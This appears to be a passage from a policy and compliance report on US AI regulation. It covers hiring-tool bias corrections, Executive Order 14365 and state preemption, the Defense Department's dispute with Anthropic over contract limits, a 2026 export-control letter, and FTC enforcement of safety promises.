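The employer could bring the ratio close to 1 by lowering the required score for women from 65 to 60, but that would be illegal in the US. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust employment test scores or use different cut-offs because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

Another correction is to change which factors the tool scores. Suppose it gives points for an unbroken work history, which lowers many mothers' scores, and the employer's own records show that this factor doesn't predict who does the job well. Removing the factor raises the ratio to 0.85 and still holds every applicant to the same standard.

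The hiring company is also safer if it removes the factor from the next version than if it re-ranks people who have already applied. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because no Black candidate had scored high enough for immediate promotion. The Court held that an employer that discards results for such a reason needs strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for discrimination. But it left employers free to consider, before they give a test, how to make it fair to everyone.

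In Executive Order 14365 (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump objects that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might "force AI models to produce false results" to avoid affecting protected groups differently. The order tells the Commerce Department to identify state laws that make models "alter their truthful outputs".

Whether a correction makes an output less truthful depends on what the output is supposed to predict. If the tool learned from recruiters' past choices, a low score may accurately predict what those recruiters would have done but poorly predict how well the applicant would work. In that case, removing the work-history factor makes the score a better predictor of the applicant's work. The objection is stronger where a factor predicts performance and differs between groups, because forcing equal selection rates would make the tool less accurate. Colorado's old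 act didn't require equal selection rates on its face, since it defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact. The order leaves out the word "unlawful".

Measuring bias doesn't alter any output, so this objection doesn't apply to it. But the order also targets state laws that compel companies to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment's free speech protections. A duty to publish audit results is therefore more open to legal challenge than a private test. If a court struck down such a duty, the employer could stop publishing and keep testing.

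Applied to the hiring tool, the four checks give different answers for different parts of the same control.

| Part | What supports or opposes it | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratios | New York City's audit law, discrimination suits, Colorado's rule on shared fault | Keep |
| Impact assessment in the 2024 act's format | No duty in Colorado; EU risk records will need much of the content | Shrink to one general document |
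| Notice to Colorado's attorney general | Nothing | Retire |
| Different cut-offs for men and women | US federal law forbids them | Stop |
| Removing factors that don't predict performance | Same standard for everyone | Keep, with the evidence |
| Human review of rejections | Colorado requires it from January 2027 | Expand |

The employer should record the tool's accuracy and impact ratio before and after each correction. The employer can then use the same record to respond to an applicant who alleges discrimination or an official who alleges that the results were distorted.

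### What Order 14365 can do to a state law

Because the order can't suspend a state law by itself, it relies on federal agencies to pressure the states. Besides setting up the Justice Department's task force, it directs the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. The Federal Communications Commission is to consider a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state laws. The FTC is to explain when its ban on deception preempts state laws that require changes to truthful outputs, though that explanation is only the agency's opinion until a court agrees.

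Grant conditions may stop enforcement of state AI laws sooner than lawsuits do. The order asks agencies to consider giving certain grants only to states that promise not to enforce their AI laws while the grant lasts. A duty could then remain in the statute but go unenforced. In that case, a company should at most pause the rule-specific layer, because the state's promise ends with the grant.

Other parts of the order suggest which state laws are safer from preemption. The draft bill it calls for may not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety or on states' own purchase and use of AI. States have also kept legislating. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law has required employers since 1 October 2026 to disclose in certain layoff notices whether AI was involved.

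A lawsuit doesn't suspend a law unless a judge orders it or the enforcer agrees to hold off. After xAI sued over Colorado's original act in April, Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Mills describes enforcement as still suspended in October, but Weiser's assurance concerned the act that the state has since repealed. The new act is due to take effect on 1 January, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that xAI's case could delay it. Zweifel-Keegan still gave that date in late November. California's rules on automated decisions begin the same day.

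Weiser's office has also offered some leniency under the new act. Its letter accompanying the draft rules of 6 October said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that such a statement doesn't bind anyone later, and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The Chamber wants lighter rules, but it is right about the letter, because Weiser's term ends in January 2027, within days of the law's start, and his successor can choose other priorities.

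The draft rules also leave open how much a tool must affect a decision before the act applies. Sun Media reports that the office asked for views on a low and a high threshold. An employer whose tool ranks or scores applicants should assume the act covers the tool. The employer would gain little from building its notices around the higher threshold and might have to extend them within weeks.

Only Congress could override all these laws at once, and it has not passed any of the bills that would. Republicans sought support for one in November 2025, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. The most detailed attempt is the 269-page House draft of June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Besides the three-year freeze on state laws, it would require audits of the largest developers twice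 a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and Roll Call quoted a safety group that thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate but saw no quick path to a law (*Congress is under pressure to act on AI*).

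The June draft would also have replaced some of the state duties it removed with federal ones. A frontier developer that stopped preparing for Illinois's yearly audits because it expected preemption would have needed the same preparation sooner for the federal audits.

### When the government objects to the safeguard

In 2026 the US Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) punished the AI developer Anthropic for safeguards that no law required or forbade. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed many uses of its Claude models, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. From autumn 2025 the department insisted on a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions and kept those two.

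On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these facts as undisputed.

The department's case rests on who should decide how the military uses a lawful tool. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on the appeal court's opinion, summarizes a security argument that Under Secretary Emil Michael added in a memo. The memo said that Anthropic could change the model's guardrails and weights, and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael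 doubted that the company could be trusted not to disable the software.

Anthropic answered that its testing had not shown Claude to be reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. The two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used the model. It repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

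Two federal courts have reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The court noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers, but held that the department could not impose such broad penalties.

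On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department under a broader procurement law from 2018. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that the law's definition of a risk covers a supplier that limits what its product can do, whatever the supplier's motives. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department will need new versions. The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was targeting sabotage and deception, not suppliers that openly enforce restrictions they have disclosed.

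On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

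While the September ruling stands, a developer that wants defence work may have to choose between keeping a limit and keeping the customer. That choice is easier before it bids. If it has already decided which limits it won't give up, and has kept the test results that support them, it can tell the customer at the start, and the customer can go elsewhere without a crisis. A separate government version also helps, because the developer can make concessions in it without changing the safeguards for everybody else.

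The Department of War ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days, which also affected companies that had built Claude into their own products for the department. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that Justice Department lawyers in the California case said contractors could still use Claude for other customers. A contractor can act on that distinction only if it knows which of its projects depend on which model.

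### The June export letter

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic too, for another reason. A letter to the company required a licence before any foreign person could access two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

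Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). If that fear was justified, a public debate beforehand would have given those services time to act. Critics objected to the method. A Harvard Law Review essay describes a secret letter, sent without warning, that in effect withdrew a technology worldwide, and notes that the law hasn't settled whether a model's reply to someone abroad counts as an export. The department's export-control chief told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require one to (S&P Global, 2026).

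Two weeks after imposing export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the Commerce Department let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). By mid-July it had withdrawn the controls on both models after a review with Anthropic, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

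A provider that can't tell which users are foreign nationals can obey such a letter only by cutting off every user. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* therefore advises companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality, and to plan for losing a model suddenly. But asking every user for a passport conflicts with the GDPR's rule that companies collect no more personal data than they need, and a withdrawn order is a weak justification for collecting passport data.

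A better control is the ability to switch a model off for one customer, organization or country at a time. It would have helped in June, when the trusted partners regained access before others, and it helps contain security incidents. The nationality check can remain a written plan until a rule requires it. A company that started collecting nationality data in June only because of the letter should delete it, because that reason no longer applies.

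### Promises that outlast the law

The FTC Act bans deceptive practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, even if the company didn't mean to mislead them. Suppose the hiring-tool company states on its website that it tests every version for bias. If the company stops testing after Colorado's repeal but leaves that statement online, the statement becomes false.

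The FTC has enforced a promise after a court struck down the legal scheme behind it. In 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million, mainly because it had targeted advertising using phone numbers that people gave for security. The complaint also alleged that Twitter had falsely claimed to follow the principles of Privacy Shield, which the EU's Court of Justice had invalidated in 2020. The ruling ended the scheme's value in Europe but did not excuse what Twitter had told its users. But the size of the payment depended on an FTC order that Twitter had been under since 2011. A company's first deception usually leads to an order rather than a fine.

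The FTC's 2026 inquiries may test how far this reaches into AI safety. On 14 October, the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to one unnamed person whose account Bot Mutiny relays in *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). On 26 October, the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

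Agencies use such demands to gather evidence, without alleging wrongdoing. But an agency that asks for marketing materials and safeguard records together can compare what a company claimed with what it did. That comparison can cause the company trouble even without a federal AI safety law. If the FTC loses interest under a later president, state attorneys general can make the same comparison under state law, as eight of them are doing in their suit against OpenAI.

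Some companies will avoid the risk by promising less, which would leave customers knowing less about the products they buy. Large frontier developers can't stay silent, because California requires them to publish a safety framework, but a company that sells hiring software usually can. A more useful response is to promise only what someone inside the company can prove, such as "we calculate impact ratios for every version before release" instead of "our tool is unbiased".

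If the company decides to retire the tests, it first has to find every copy of the promise, including those in sales contracts, product documentation and answers to customers' questionnaires. It should publish the new wording before the tests stop and apply it only from then on. In 2004 the FTC settled a case against Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses. Gateway had promised not to rent out customers' personal data, then changed its privacy policy and applied the new version to data it had already collected. A company that ends its bias tests in March should therefore be able to produce results for every version it released before then.
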